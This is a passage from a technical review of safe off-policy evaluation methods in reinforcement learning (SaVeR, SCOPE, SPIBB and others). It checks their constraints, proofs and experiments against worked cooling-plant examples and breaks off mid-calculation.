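*SaVeR*, by Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, extends the problem to episodes with several steps. Its algorithm, also called SaVeR (for Safe Variance Reduction), changes the behaviour policy as it learns during the trial.

Each action produces a reward and a separate constraint value. Write $U(\mu)$ for the expected total constraint value of an episode under policy $\mu$. If $\mu_j$ is the policy in episode $j$ and the trial has $K$ episodes, the requirement is

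$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} U(\mu_j) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,U(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } k \le K.$$

The constraint applies to a running total, as in conservative bandits. This total must stay high, unlike the costs in a CMDP. In a cooling plant, it could be the number of minutes the room stays below its temperature limit. The *SaVeR* abstract calls it a cost, so a reader could mistakenly think it must stay low.

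SaVeR averages the observed rewards for each action in each state and combines these averages with the transition probabilities to calculate the target policy's value, without importance weights. The variance of this estimate depends on how noisy each action's reward is, but no longer on its mean. In a bandit, the best behaviour policy takes each action in proportion to $\pi(a)\,\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of its reward. In the earlier example with a steady and an erratic setting, one try of the steady setting reveals its reward exactly, so all the remaining rounds should use the erratic one. The standard error then reaches 0.1 after about 100 rounds, compared with 232 rounds under the best importance-sampling policy, but nearly all of the 100 rounds use the erratic setting.

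For several steps, the rule also counts the noise that lies ahead:

$$\mu^*(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,M(s')^2}.$$

$M(s)$ is the sum of the right-hand side over all actions in state $s$. It measures how much the rewards from that state onwards contribute to the uncertainty. SaVeR estimates the noise from the data and adds a margin that shrinks with more observations, so it does not neglect an action because a few early rewards happened to be similar. At each step, it takes the action furthest behind its intended share.

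A safety budget determines when SaVeR may use this policy. The budget is a cautious estimate of the total constraint value so far, minus the total that the constraint requires. Before each episode, SaVeR chooses among three policies:

- If the budget is negative, it runs the baseline.
- If the budget is not negative and the trial is still in its first $\sqrt{K}$ episodes, it runs an exploration policy to learn the constraint values of the target's actions.
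- If the budget is not negative and those episodes are over, it runs the variance-reducing policy.

In a trial of 10,000 episodes, exploration can therefore happen only in the first 100. Exploration needs its own policy because the variance-reducing policy may rarely take actions that contribute little to the variance, and the constraint values of those actions still matter.

SaVeR can break the constraint because its switch checks the budget before an episode without checking whether the budget can cover that episode. Suppose the baseline's constraint value is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the total must average at least 9 per episode. The budget starts at zero, and SaVeR explores in the first episode because zero is not negative. If the exploration policy has a constraint value of 2, the total is 2 instead of the required 9, which violates the constraint. Each baseline episode then recovers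 only one unit of the shortfall. The conservative bandit algorithm avoids this by checking the total in advance.

The theory also allows such lapses. It limits the number of episodes with a negative budget, but the limit grows in proportion to the length of the trial. Some of these episodes will be false alarms because the budget uses cautious estimates.

### When the noisy action is the unsafe one

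Mukherjee and colleagues prove that requiring safety sometimes permanently reduces accuracy. Their example is a three-armed bandit with $\alpha = 0.25$ and a target policy that chooses each arm with equal probability.

| Arm | Constraint value | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Almost all the uncertainty about the target's value comes from arm 2, so the best unconstrained policy uses that arm in 99% of the rounds. But the average constraint value must be at least $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, and arm 2 contributes nothing. Even if all the other rounds go to arm 1, arm 2 can have at most half of the total. (The paper's calculation gives it three eighths, but its conclusion is the same.)

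With $n$ rounds, the mean squared error is about $0.007/n$ without the constraint and $0.014/n$ with it. A safe trial therefore needs twice as many rounds for the same accuracy, regardless of how long it runs or how much the operator knows about the arms. Mukherjee and colleagues call such problems intractable because no safe method can shrink the gap between its error and the unconstrained optimum at the faster rate of $n^{-3/2}$, but the safe estimate still converges to the right value.

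The paper introduces a tractability condition to exclude these cases. Under this condition, the trial must be able to run the risky episodes it needs without violating the safety constraint. The worst behaviour policy falls short of the baseline's constraint value by some fraction. That fraction, multiplied by the number of episodes for which the policy must run, must be at most $\alpha$ times the total number of episodes. If the policy falls short by half and $\alpha$ is 0.1, it can run in at most one fifth of the episodes.

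The final version of the condition appears to contain an error. Mukherjee and colleagues state it as a minimum length for the trial, but in deriving it they divide by a negative number without reversing the inequality. Reversing it gives a maximum length. A maximum makes sense because the number of risky episodes needed grows almost in proportion to the trial's length, so a longer trial does not make the safety constraint easier to meet. The later theorems assume the condition as printed, so it is unclear exactly which problems they cover.

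Accuracy and safety do not always conflict. Douglas and colleagues study recommendations on a streaming service, where the reward is 1 if the user plays the recommended item and 0 otherwise. For this reward, the mean square equals the mean, so the best importance-sampling policy is $\mu(a) \propto \pi(a)\sqrt{r_a}$, which gives more weight to items that users are more likely to play. They prove that this policy earns at least as much as the target policy and evaluates the target at least as accurately as running it would.

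In one example, users play the first item with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the target policy recommends the first 10% of the time. The best behaviour policy recommends it 25% of the time, which raises the expected reward from 0.18 to 0.30 and lowers the variance by about a quarter. But the guarantee is relative to the target, so the behaviour policy may not satisfy a constraint based on the baseline. A baseline that always recommends the first item earns 0.9, three times as much as this behaviour policy.

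The policy also requires accurate knowledge of the reward probabilities. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy predictions without adjustment increases the variance, and recommend shrinking them towards their average. But even rough knowledge can help a lot when there are many actions. In a simulation with 10,000 items, a policy that chose among the ten with the highest predicted rewards needed 1,000 observations to match the accuracy that uniform sampling reached with 100,000. The target policy in that simulation recommended the ten truly best items, so good predictions were especially helpful.

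### How quickly SaVeR approaches the best safe method

The main theoretical result for SaVeR concerns its regret. In most bandit research regret means lost reward, but *SaVeR* defines it as the extra mean squared error compared with a method called the safe oracle. Unlike SaVeR, the oracle is given the noise level of every action, but not the actions' mean rewards or constraint values. It follows the same three-way switch as SaVeR.

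Under the tractability condition, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the regret shrinks at a rate of $n^{-3/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the total number of steps, and that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate. The error shrinks at a rate of $1/n$. If a trial becomes 100 times longer, the error falls by a factor of 100 and the regret by a factor of 1,000, so the extra error from not knowing the noise in advance eventually becomes a negligible part of the total. If the operator runs the target instead, the extra error shrinks only at a rate of $1/n$, so it remains the same fraction of the total.

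However, the proof compares SaVeR's error with an upper bound on the safe oracle's error, not the error itself, and that bound can be very loose. For the three-armed bandit, the bound's formula gives more than 100 times the lowest unconstrained error, while the best safe allocation has only twice that lowest error. A method could match the bound and still be far less accurate than the best safe method, so the experiments are better evidence of how well SaVeR works.

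### Four tests of SaVeR

Mukherjee and colleagues compared SaVeR with the safe oracle and with a method they call safe on-policy, which runs the target policy when the budget is not negative and the baseline policy otherwise. In the two bandit tests, they also included SEPEC.

The first test resembles the three-armed bandit. The baseline action has a mean reward of 0.5, another action has 0.9, and both have almost no noise. The remaining actions have means of 0.02 to 0.03 and a variance of 40. The constraint values equal the mean rewards, so the noisy actions are also the unsafe ones. The target policy takes them in 20% of the rounds, while the unconstrained optimum would take them in over 99%. SaVeR built up its budget by taking the action with mean 0.9 and used that budget to take the noisy actions. It had a lower error than SEPEC and safe on-policy, which both stayed well above the required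 total and so left much of their budget unused.

SEPEC was at a disadvantage in this comparison. With a deterministic baseline and no earlier data, its floor requires the baseline action in at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the rounds, and SEPEC cannot relax this requirement as it learns. It also uses importance weights, which Mukherjee and colleagues give as a reason for its slower progress in the second test. That test used MovieLens film ratings, with 30 films as the actions and 8,000 rounds. SaVeR again had the lowest error of the three practical methods.

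The third test was a tree of 15 states with two actions in each. The target policy takes the quiet action 95% of the time and the noisy one 5%. At the last step, the variance-reducing policy would take the noisy action about 70% of the time. SaVeR eventually matched the oracle's error. In the fourth test, a 4×4 grid with random movement, SaVeR also matched the oracle and beat the safe on-policy method. All the methods satisfied the constraint in the reported results.

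Inconsistencies in the paper make it hard to tell how demanding the last three tests were. Mukherjee and colleagues write that they gave the noisy actions high constraint values, which would make those actions the safe ones and remove most of the conflict between accuracy and safety. But they call the noisy actions unsafe when they discuss the film and grid tests. They also list a variance of 0.01 for both the quiet and the noisy moves in the grid, presumably a misprint. The first test is therefore the clearest evidence that SaVeR can handle a conflict between accuracy and safety.

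### Assumptions that a real plant may not meet

SaVeR's analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are known. For a cooling plant, this means knowing how every setting affects the temperature five minutes later, which is often the hardest thing to model. The robust method of Chen and colleagues allows for errors in these probabilities, but it has no safety constraint. Errors are also more harmful in SaVeR than in methods based on importance sampling, whose estimates stay unbiased. SaVeR uses the transition probabilities to calculate both the target's value and the safety budget, so a wrong model can bias the estimate and make a dangerous policy appear to be within that budget.

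The assumption of a deterministic baseline is easier to meet, since many existing controllers follow fixed rules. The tree assumption is much more restrictive because it allows only one sequence of actions to lead to each state, whereas a real room can reach the same temperature in many ways. When paths merge, the best probabilities in different states depend on one another and no longer have an explicit formula, so SaVeR uses the tree formula as an approximation. The approximation worked on the grid, where paths merge, but the theorems do not cover that case.

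Both methods define safety as a percentage of the baseline's performance, which only makes sense for quantities that cannot be negative. If the reward is minus the energy used and the baseline scores −20, a policy required to reach 80% of that value must score at least −16, so the baseline itself breaks the constraint. Adding a constant to the reward fixes this, but the choice of constant determines how strict the limit is. With a reward of 30 minus the energy used, the baseline scores 10 and a tolerance of 20% allows 2 extra units of energy per hour. With 100 minus the energy used, the baseline scores 80 and the same tolerance allows 16.

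The constraints also apply only to expected values, so a single episode can go very badly under either method. SaVeR's running total permits long bad periods too. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, 900 baseline episodes allow the next 100 to have a constraint value of zero. SEPEC prevents this by limiting the expected reward of every round. But SEPEC's constraint, like the basic SPI guarantee, covers only reward, not overheating.

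Both methods need a baseline policy that people already accept as safe, which a newly built plant may not have. SaVeR also requires the baseline's constraint value to be known in advance.

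## Safe data collection measured against the target policy

Every evaluation has a target policy, even when there is no trusted baseline. In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues use the target itself as the standard of safety. Their method, Safety-Constrained Optimal Policy Evaluation (SCOPE), looks for a behaviour policy $\mu$ with low variance that satisfies

$$J^c(\mu) \le (1+\epsilon)\,J^c(\pi),$$

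where $\epsilon \ge 0$ is a tolerance chosen by the operator. With $\epsilon = 0$, an episode of the trial may cause no more harm, on average, than an episode of the target would. Cost is separate from reward here, so the constraint can cover overheating directly.

Comparing against the target policy makes sense because the usual alternative is to run that policy. An operator willing to do so should also accept a trial with no higher safety cost per episode. Chen and colleagues mention that a fixed limit could replace the right-hand side of the constraint, but then there may be no solution. For example, no policy can meet a limit of 0.3 degrees if every setting overheats the room by at least 0.5 degrees.

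### The proof for one step

For an episode with one step, SCOPE solves this problem in each state $s$:

$$\min_\mu\ \sum_a \frac{\pi(a|s)^2\,r(s,a)^2}{\mu(a|s)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,c(s,a) \le (1+\epsilon)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,c(s,a).$$

The first sum is the part of the variance that depends on $\mu$. It is convex, and the constraint is linear in $\mu$, so standard software can find the minimum.

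The target always satisfies the constraint, because its own cost is at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times itself. A solution therefore exists. The best permitted policy $\mu^*$ must do at least as well as the target, which is one of the candidates, and running the target gives every reward a weight of 1. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mu^*}(\rho r) \le \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r).$$

This second guarantee would also fail under a fixed limit. If the target policy broke the limit, it would be excluded, and the best permitted policy could have a higher variance than the target policy.

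When the constraint matters, the solution has the form

$$\mu^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,|r(s,a)|}{\sqrt{\nu + \lambda\,c(s,a)}},$$

with $\nu$ and $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1 and the cost equals the limit. Without the $\lambda$ term, this is the earlier rule for the lowest variance. The new term makes costly actions less likely.

Splitting the erratic setting from the earlier example into two shows the effect. Both have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, but the hot one overheats the room by 1 degree and the cool one does not. The steady setting always earns 1 and causes no overheating. The target policy picks the steady setting 80% of the time and each erratic setting 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues assume noise-free rewards, but the argument also works with the mean square reward $m(a)$ in place of $r^2$.

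| Behaviour policy | Steady, cool, hot | Variance | Degrees per episode | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 | Total degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 500 | 50 |
| SCOPE with $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.10 | 351 | 35 |
| Lowest variance, no constraint | 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 232 | 65 |

SCOPE collects more data on the cool erratic setting and leaves the hot setting at 10%. Its trial is 30% shorter than running the target policy and causes 30% less total overheating. The unconstrained trial is the shortest but causes the most overheating.

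The reduction depends on having a noisy action that does little harm when tried. The original version of the example had only one erratic setting. If that setting overheats the room by 1 degree, then with $\epsilon = 0$ the behaviour policy may use it at most 20% of the time, as the target does, and SCOPE returns the target. Raising $\epsilon$ to 1 shortens the trial from 500 episodes to 267 but raises the total overheating from 100 degrees to 107.

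SCOPE also offers no saving if the target policy is deterministic. Importance sampling gives zero weight to data on any action the target wouldn't take, so the best behaviour policy is the target itself, as Douglas and colleagues point out for one-step problems. Many industrial controllers follow fixed rules, so SCOPE can't shorten their evaluation.

### Working backwards through an episode

For longer episodes, Chen and colleagues start at the last step, where the one-step solution applies, and work back to the first. At each earlier step, the behaviour policy for later steps is already fixed, so its variance and cost are known.

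An extended reward $u_t(s,a)$ replaces the squared reward. It is the $u(s,a)$ of the unconstrained problem, with the later variance taken under SCOPE's own behaviour policy. SCOPE then solves

$$\min_{\mu_t}\ \sum_a \frac{\pi(a|s)^2\,u_t(s,a)}{\mu_t(a|s)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \mu_t(a|s)\,q^c_{\mu,t}(s,a) \le (1+\epsilon)\,v^c_{\pi,t}(s).$$

Here $q^c_{\mu,t}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the behaviour policy, and $v^c_{\pi,t}(s)$ is the expected cost of following the target policy from state $s$.

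The target's action probabilities are still permitted at every step. Even if the later steps cost the maximum allowed, $(1+\epsilon)$ times what they would under the target, following the target at the current step doesn't increase the immediate cost, so the total stays within $(1+\epsilon)$ times the target's.

The variance guarantee also carries over. Write $V(\mu_t, \mu_{\text{later}})$ for the variance when one policy acts now and another acts afterwards. Then

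$$V(\mu^*_t, \mu^*_{\text{later}}) \ \le\ V(\pi_t, \mu^*_{\text{later}}) \ \le\ V(\pi_t, \pi_{\text{later}}).$$

The first inequality holds because the target was a candidate at the current step. The second holds because the later steps have already reduced the variance. The published proof treats the last two quantities as equal, which they generally are not, but backward induction corrects the proof and the theorem still holds.

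Chen and colleagues also call their behaviour policy globally optimal, which is not true in general. For example, suppose an episode has two steps and $\epsilon = 0$. At the first step, the choices are the steady setting and one erratic setting that overheats the room by 1 degree. The target policy picks the erratic setting 20% of the time. At the second step, the choices are two settings that both earn exactly 1, one of which also overheats the room by 1 degree. The target policy picks each half the time.

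SCOPE begins with the second step and copies the target there, because equal weights give zero variance. This uses up the second step's allowance of 0.5 degrees, so SCOPE can only copy the target in the first step too, and the variance is 5.0. A better policy would use the hot setting only 40% of the time in the second step. That frees 0.1 degrees, enough to raise use of the erratic setting from 20% to 30% in the first step. This policy meets the limit at both steps and has a variance of 3.6. Solving backwards guarantees a variance no higher than the target's, but it can miss most of the possible reduction because it never accepts slightly more variance in a later step to achieve a larger reduction in an earlier one.

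### A limit in every state

SCOPE enforces a stricter constraint than the one on the whole episode. If the expected cost is within the limit from every starting state, it is also within the limit on average, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose half of all days are cool and half are hot, and the target causes no overheating on cool days and 2 degrees on hot days. With $\epsilon = 0$, the limit on the average would allow 1 degree of overheating every day, but the limit in each state allows none on cool days, even if the trial causes less than 2 degrees on hot ones.

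This protects states that the target policy handles safely. If the target has no expected cost in a state, the behaviour policy can't have any there either, whatever the value of $\epsilon$, because its limit is a multiple of the target's expected cost. However, the variance is higher, because the trial can't lower the cost in one state to allow a higher cost in another, where it could learn more.

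### Estimating the quantities from logs

The operator does not know the expected returns or costs, so SCOPE estimates them from logged data. Each record contains the time step, state, action, reward, cost and next state. As with ODI, the records can be fragments of episodes from unknown policies.

Chen and colleagues use fitted Q-evaluation, a regression method that starts with the last step and trains a small neural network to predict the target's future reward or cost. The extended reward follows a recursion similar to ODI's:

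$$u_t(s,a) = 2\,r\,q_\pi(s,a) - r^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(A'|S')}{\mu^*(A'|S')}\,u_{t+1}(S',A')\right],$$

where $S'$ is the next state and the target draws $A'$. In ODI the ratio is always 1. With $u_t$ in hand, a standard solver finds the action probabilities in each state.

The constraint in the theory requires the future cost of the behaviour policy, but the published algorithm estimates only the future cost of the target. With $\epsilon = 0$ the constraint still holds, because if every step is no costlier than the target's own choice, the whole episode is no costlier either. With a positive $\epsilon$ the excess can build up. If cost arises only at the end of a ten-step episode and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, each step could raise the expected cost by 10%, and the total could reach 2.6 times the target's instead of 1.1 times. All the experiments use $\epsilon = 0$, so they do not test this.

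### Seven tests

Two of the tests use grids with 1,000 and 27,000 states, counting each time step separately. The agent moves in the chosen direction 90% of the time and at random otherwise. The other five use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, with episodes of 100 steps. In each test, Chen and colleagues ran every method 30 times on each of 30 target policies, for a total of 900 runs per method. All methods learned from the same 1,000 logged episodes, which came from 30 policies of varying quality.

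In the table, running the target policy has a variance of 1, a cost per episode of 1, and a total cost of 1,000. The last two columns give the total cost each method needed to match the accuracy of 1,000 episodes of the target policy.

| Test | Variance: SCOPE | Variance: ODI | Cost per episode: SCOPE | Cost per episode: ODI | Total cost: SCOPE | Total cost: ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.60 | 472 | 738 |
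| Grid, 27,000 states | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 487 | 765 |
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 746 | 1,136 |
| Hopper | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 552 | 824 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 681 | 1,014 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 1.74 | 425 | 615 |
| Walker | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 694 | 1,031 |

ODI always had a slightly lower variance, but its episodes incurred 40% to 74% more cost than the target policy's. On Ant, Walker and the double pendulum, its total cost was higher than the target policy's would have been, even though its trial was shorter. SCOPE lowered both the variance and the cost per episode in every test, and its total savings on the robot tasks were 25.4% to 57.5%. ROS's variance and cost per episode stayed close to the target policy's.

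SCOPE's average cost was below the limit of 1, as one would expect with a separate limit in every state. In some states the low-variance policy happens to have a lower cost than the target policy, and SCOPE cannot use the difference to allow a higher cost in other states.

The paper's main text gives different totals for the grid, 425 for SCOPE and 880 for ODI. The table uses the figures from the appendix, which are more credible because they match the variance multiplied by the cost per episode ($0.547 \times 0.861 \approx 0.47$). 425 is also the result for the inverted pendulum, so it may have been copied by mistake.

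These costs are a weak measure of danger. On the robot tasks, the cost is the size of the control signal, chosen because large movements can cause sudden changes in the robot's state. The methods also controlled only one dimension of the robot's action, and the original trained policy controlled the rest. On the grids, Chen and colleagues generated rewards and costs at random. If the two were independent, a method that ignores cost should incur about the same cost as the target policy on average, but ODI's cost was 60% higher, and the paper doesn't explain why.

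The results are also averages over 30 target policies. The constraint is supposed to hold for each policy, but some could have a cost above 1 even though the average is 0.86. The experiments therefore show that SCOPE reduces cost on average, but not how often it exceeds the limit.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Chen and colleagues write that SCOPE strictly satisfies its safety constraints. Their theorem proves this when the expected costs are known exactly, but the algorithm estimates them and adds no margin for error. Suppose the logs in the three-setting example contain only a few hours of the hot erratic setting, and the room happened to stay cool in all of them. The estimated cost is then zero for every setting, so the constraint has no effect and SCOPE returns the unconstrained policy. That policy overheats the room by 0.28 degrees per episode, nearly three times the limit.

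If the regression underestimates every cost by half, both sides of the constraint shrink equally and the solution stays the same. Errors are dangerous when they make one action look safer relative to another than it really is.

As long as the behaviour policy has coverage, errors in the estimated rewards can lengthen the trial but not bias its result. An error in the estimated costs leads directly to more harm during the trial, and the final estimate of the target policy's value does not show this.

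Logs from a careful controller make such errors more likely. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in policy learning, in which a safer policy produces fewer examples of violations, making it harder to estimate which actions are dangerous. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) identifies biased estimates of total cost as one reason methods that learn from other policies' data break their limits. Both papers are about finding better policies, but SCOPE depends on the same kind of estimate.

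The plant may also have changed since the operator recorded the logs, which Chen and colleagues (2026) identify as a weakness of ODI. For SCOPE, such a change could raise the cost as well as the variance.

Even with perfect estimates, a limit on average cost permits rare disasters, and SCOPE can make them more frequent than the target would. Suppose one setting overheats the room by 1 degree every hour, and another overheats it by 100 degrees in one hour out of 100. Every mixture of the two has an average cost of 1 degree, so the constraint permits all of them. A target that uses the second setting 10% of the time has a disaster about once in 1,000 hours. If the second setting also has noisier rewards, SCOPE will use it more. If SCOPE used it 50% of the time, there would be a disaster about once in 200 hours.

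Peng, Guo and colleagues describe a related problem in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They found that a language model can meet a safety limit on average while violating it in individual cases, which they call "safety compensation". SCOPE's separate limit in each state prevents some of this, because a careful response in one state can't offset a harmful one in another. However, good and bad outcomes of the same action can still average out.

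The operator could define the cost as 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, so that the constraint limits the expected number of disasters. But then the operator needs logs with enough disasters to learn which actions cause them. Tangri and Calliess face the same difficulty when costs are rare.

Finally, a limit set relative to the target policy does not ensure that the target itself is safe. If the target overheats the room by 10 degrees on average, a trial with $\epsilon = 0$ may do so too. SCOPE may need fewer episodes, but the first one could still damage the servers. An operator with a firm limit would need a fixed threshold, which could make the trial very long. In the three-setting example, lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.02 degrees per episode raises the number of episodes from 351 to 1,375. Total overheating falls only from 35 degrees to about 28, because the estimate still needs data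 on the hot setting.

### When there is little logged data

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour policy may be inaccurate if the logs are too small, "perhaps containing merely a single data tuple". In that case they recommend on-policy evaluation as "a safe backup", but they do not say how much data is enough.

There is a good argument for this advice within their definition of safety. Suppose the operator knows only that costs are not negative, and requires the one-step constraint to hold for every possible cost function. The argument behind SEPEC's floors then gives a ceiling over each of the target's actions:

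$$\mu(a) \le (1+\epsilon)\,\pi(a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, only the target policy meets this rule. Running the target is also sensible for accuracy, because it minimises the worst-case error when the rewards are unknown.

But the backup is safe only if the target policy is safe. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, write that a new policy usually cannot be deployed just to learn how well it performs, because online tests are costly, risky and slow. An operator with few logs also knows little about the target's dangers, so following the advice means running the target when there is least evidence that it is harmless. If the operator has a trusted baseline, it would be safer to use SEPEC's floors or to keep running the baseline and collect more data first.

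Another option, which Biswas and Zhu study for one-step problems, is to buy more data from several existing policies, each with its own price per observation. Their algorithm repeatedly buys from the policy that most reduces the estimated variance per unit of money. The method works only if the existing policies together try every action that the target takes, though no single policy has to try them all. The prices represent money, not harm, but the approach has a safety advantage because no new policy has to run.

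The operator also doesn't have to choose between trusting the logs fully and ignoring them. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the ceiling lets both erratic settings in the example rise from 10% to 15%. This lowers the variance from 5.0 to 3.4 without any knowledge of the costs, though the operator must know which settings are noisy. For the rewards, the shrinkage that Douglas and colleagues recommend is a more gradual approach. The weight on the average is

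$$w = \frac{\text{variance of the prediction error}}{\text{variance of the prediction error} + \text{variance of the true rewards across actions}}.$$

When the predictions are mostly noise, $w$ is close to 1, all actions look alike, and the behaviour policy nearly matches the target policy. As the predictions improve, the behaviour policy moves towards the low-variance policy. This method protects only accuracy, so a safe version would need a similar adjustment for costs.

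### Why collect new data at all

SCOPE needs logs to design the trial, and fitted Q-evaluation already predicts the target policy's returns from those logs. Averaging these predictions over the starting states would estimate the policy's value without running anything on the plant.

Chen and colleagues reply that the logs often differ from the data the target policy would produce, and that the resulting bias is hard to control or remove. A regression must extrapolate to actions that are rare in the logs, and the logs alone are not enough to measure its error. Importance sampling avoids this extrapolation, but it requires the action probabilities of the policies that produced the logs, and these may be unknown. In a new trial, the operator sets these probabilities. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* also notes that many practitioners who train policies only on logged data still run them on the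 real system to measure final performance.

SCOPE is most useful when the logs are good enough to choose a behaviour policy, because they show fairly well which actions are dangerous, but not good enough to estimate the target's value reliably. If the logs cover the target's actions well and record the probabilities, the operator should evaluate the target from them and avoid the risk of a trial. If they contain almost nothing about some of those actions, SCOPE's cost estimates will be unreliable too.

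## One small problem solved in three ways

A problem with one step and three actions is small enough to solve by hand as constrained optimisation, as safe policy improvement and as safety-constrained evaluation. Its rewards and costs are deterministic.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Probability under the existing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |

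The existing policy has a value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.3$ and an expected cost of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.9$, which is exactly the cost limit. The operator has logs of 100 episodes under this policy, with 50 observations of A, 40 of B and 10 of C.

### The best policy within the limit

Switching from A to B gains 1 unit of reward for 1 unit of cost. Switching from A to C gains 9 units for 5, or 1.8 per unit of cost. C is the better use of the allowance, so the best policy spends all of it there. It takes C with probability $0.9/5 = 0.18$ and A the rest of the time:

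$$\pi = (0.82,\ 0,\ 0.18), \qquad J(\pi) = 0.82 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 10 = 2.62.$$

The Lagrange multiplier is 1.8. With this multiplier, A and C are both worth 1, since $10 - 1.8 \times 5 = 1$, while B is worth 0.2. A one-step problem with a single cost limit always has an optimal policy that uses at most two actions, so it is normal for the search to drop some actions.

### The improvement that the logs support

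SPIBB ignores the costs and changes the probabilities only of actions with enough observations. With a threshold of 20, A and B have enough data but C does not, so C keeps its old probability of 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to B, the better of the two well-sampled actions. The resulting policy is $(0, 0.9, 0.1)$, with a value of $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8$ and a cost of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$.

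This policy earns more reward than the existing one, so it is a safe improvement even with a margin $\zeta$ of zero. It also exceeds the cost limit by more than half, which Laroche and colleagues' definition of safety allows because it considers only reward.

More data make the breach worse:

| Logged episodes | Observations of A, B, C | SPIBB's policy | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10, 8, 2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
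| 100 | 50, 40, 10 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 100, 80, 20 | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 episodes, SPIBB copies the existing policy and meets the cost limit only because that policy does. With 200 episodes, C reaches the threshold and SPIBB always chooses C, which brings the cost to more than five times the limit.

These improvements are certain only because the rewards have no noise, so a few observations reveal the rewards exactly. As in the earlier grid example, SPIBB's theorem guarantees nothing useful at a threshold of 20. To guarantee no loss here with 95% confidence, the threshold would have to be about 70,000.

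Adding the cost limit to SPIBB's rule leaves only the existing policy. If C stays at 0.1 and B has probability $b$, the cost is $b + 0.5$ and the value is $1.9 + b$. Staying within the limit requires $b \le 0.4$, and matching the old value requires $b \ge 0.4$. Raising the value without raising the cost requires taking C more often, and C has the least data. The method of Satija and colleagues limits the total change instead of fixing the probabilities of rare actions, so it could increase C's probability slightly.

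### Measuring the existing policy

Now the operator keeps the existing policy and wants to measure its value in a trial. Because the rewards never vary, trying each action once would be enough to calculate 2.3. Importance sampling is unnecessary here, but it shows how a cost limit changes the choice of behaviour policy. For a behaviour policy $\mu$ that covers all three actions, the variance of one weighted reward is

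$$\frac{0.25}{\mu(A)} + \frac{0.64}{\mu(B)} + \frac{1}{\mu(C)} - 2.3^2.$$

Each numerator is the square of the product of an action's reward and its probability under the target policy. Running the existing policy itself gives $0.5 + 1.6 + 10 - 5.29 = 6.81$.

Without a cost limit, the best probabilities are proportional to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, which gives about $(0.22, 0.35, 0.43)$. Every weighted reward is then exactly 2.3, so the variance is zero. But the expected cost is $(0.8 + 5 \times 1.0)/2.3 = 2.52$, nearly three times that of the existing policy.

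SCOPE with $\epsilon = 0$ allows a cost of 0.9, and the best permitted policy uses all of it. Let $x$ be the probability of C. The cost limit then gives B a probability of $0.9 - 5x$, which leaves $0.1 + 4x$ for A. The task is to minimise

$$f(x) = \frac{0.25}{0.1+4x} + \frac{0.64}{0.9-5x} + \frac{1}{x}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{(0.1+4x)^2} + \frac{3.2}{(0.9-5x)^2} - \frac{1}{x^2} = 0,$$

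which holds at $x \approx 0.133$. The behaviour policy is therefore about $(0.63, 0.23, 0.13)$. Its variance is $0.39 + 2.74 + 7.50 - 5.29 = 5.35$ to two decimal places, using unrounded terms. For a standard error of 0.1, the operator needs 535 episodes instead of 681. C is the largest source of variance, so SCOPE takes it more often and pays for this by taking B less.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, not to the trial's total cost. SCOPE's 535 episodes have a total cost of about 480, whereas the unconstrained policy finds the exact answer in one episode at an expected cost of 2.52. This comparison overstates the advantage of the unconstrained policy, which reaches zero variance only because the rewards have no noise and its designer already knows them.

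### The action that the constrained optimum never tries

The constrained optimum, $(0.82, 0, 0.18)$, also costs 0.9. An operator might hope to run it, enjoy the higher reward, and use the same data to measure the existing policy. But the weighted rewards would average

$$0.82 \times \frac{0.5}{0.82} \times 1 + 0.18 \times \frac{0.1}{0.18} \times 10 = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5,$$

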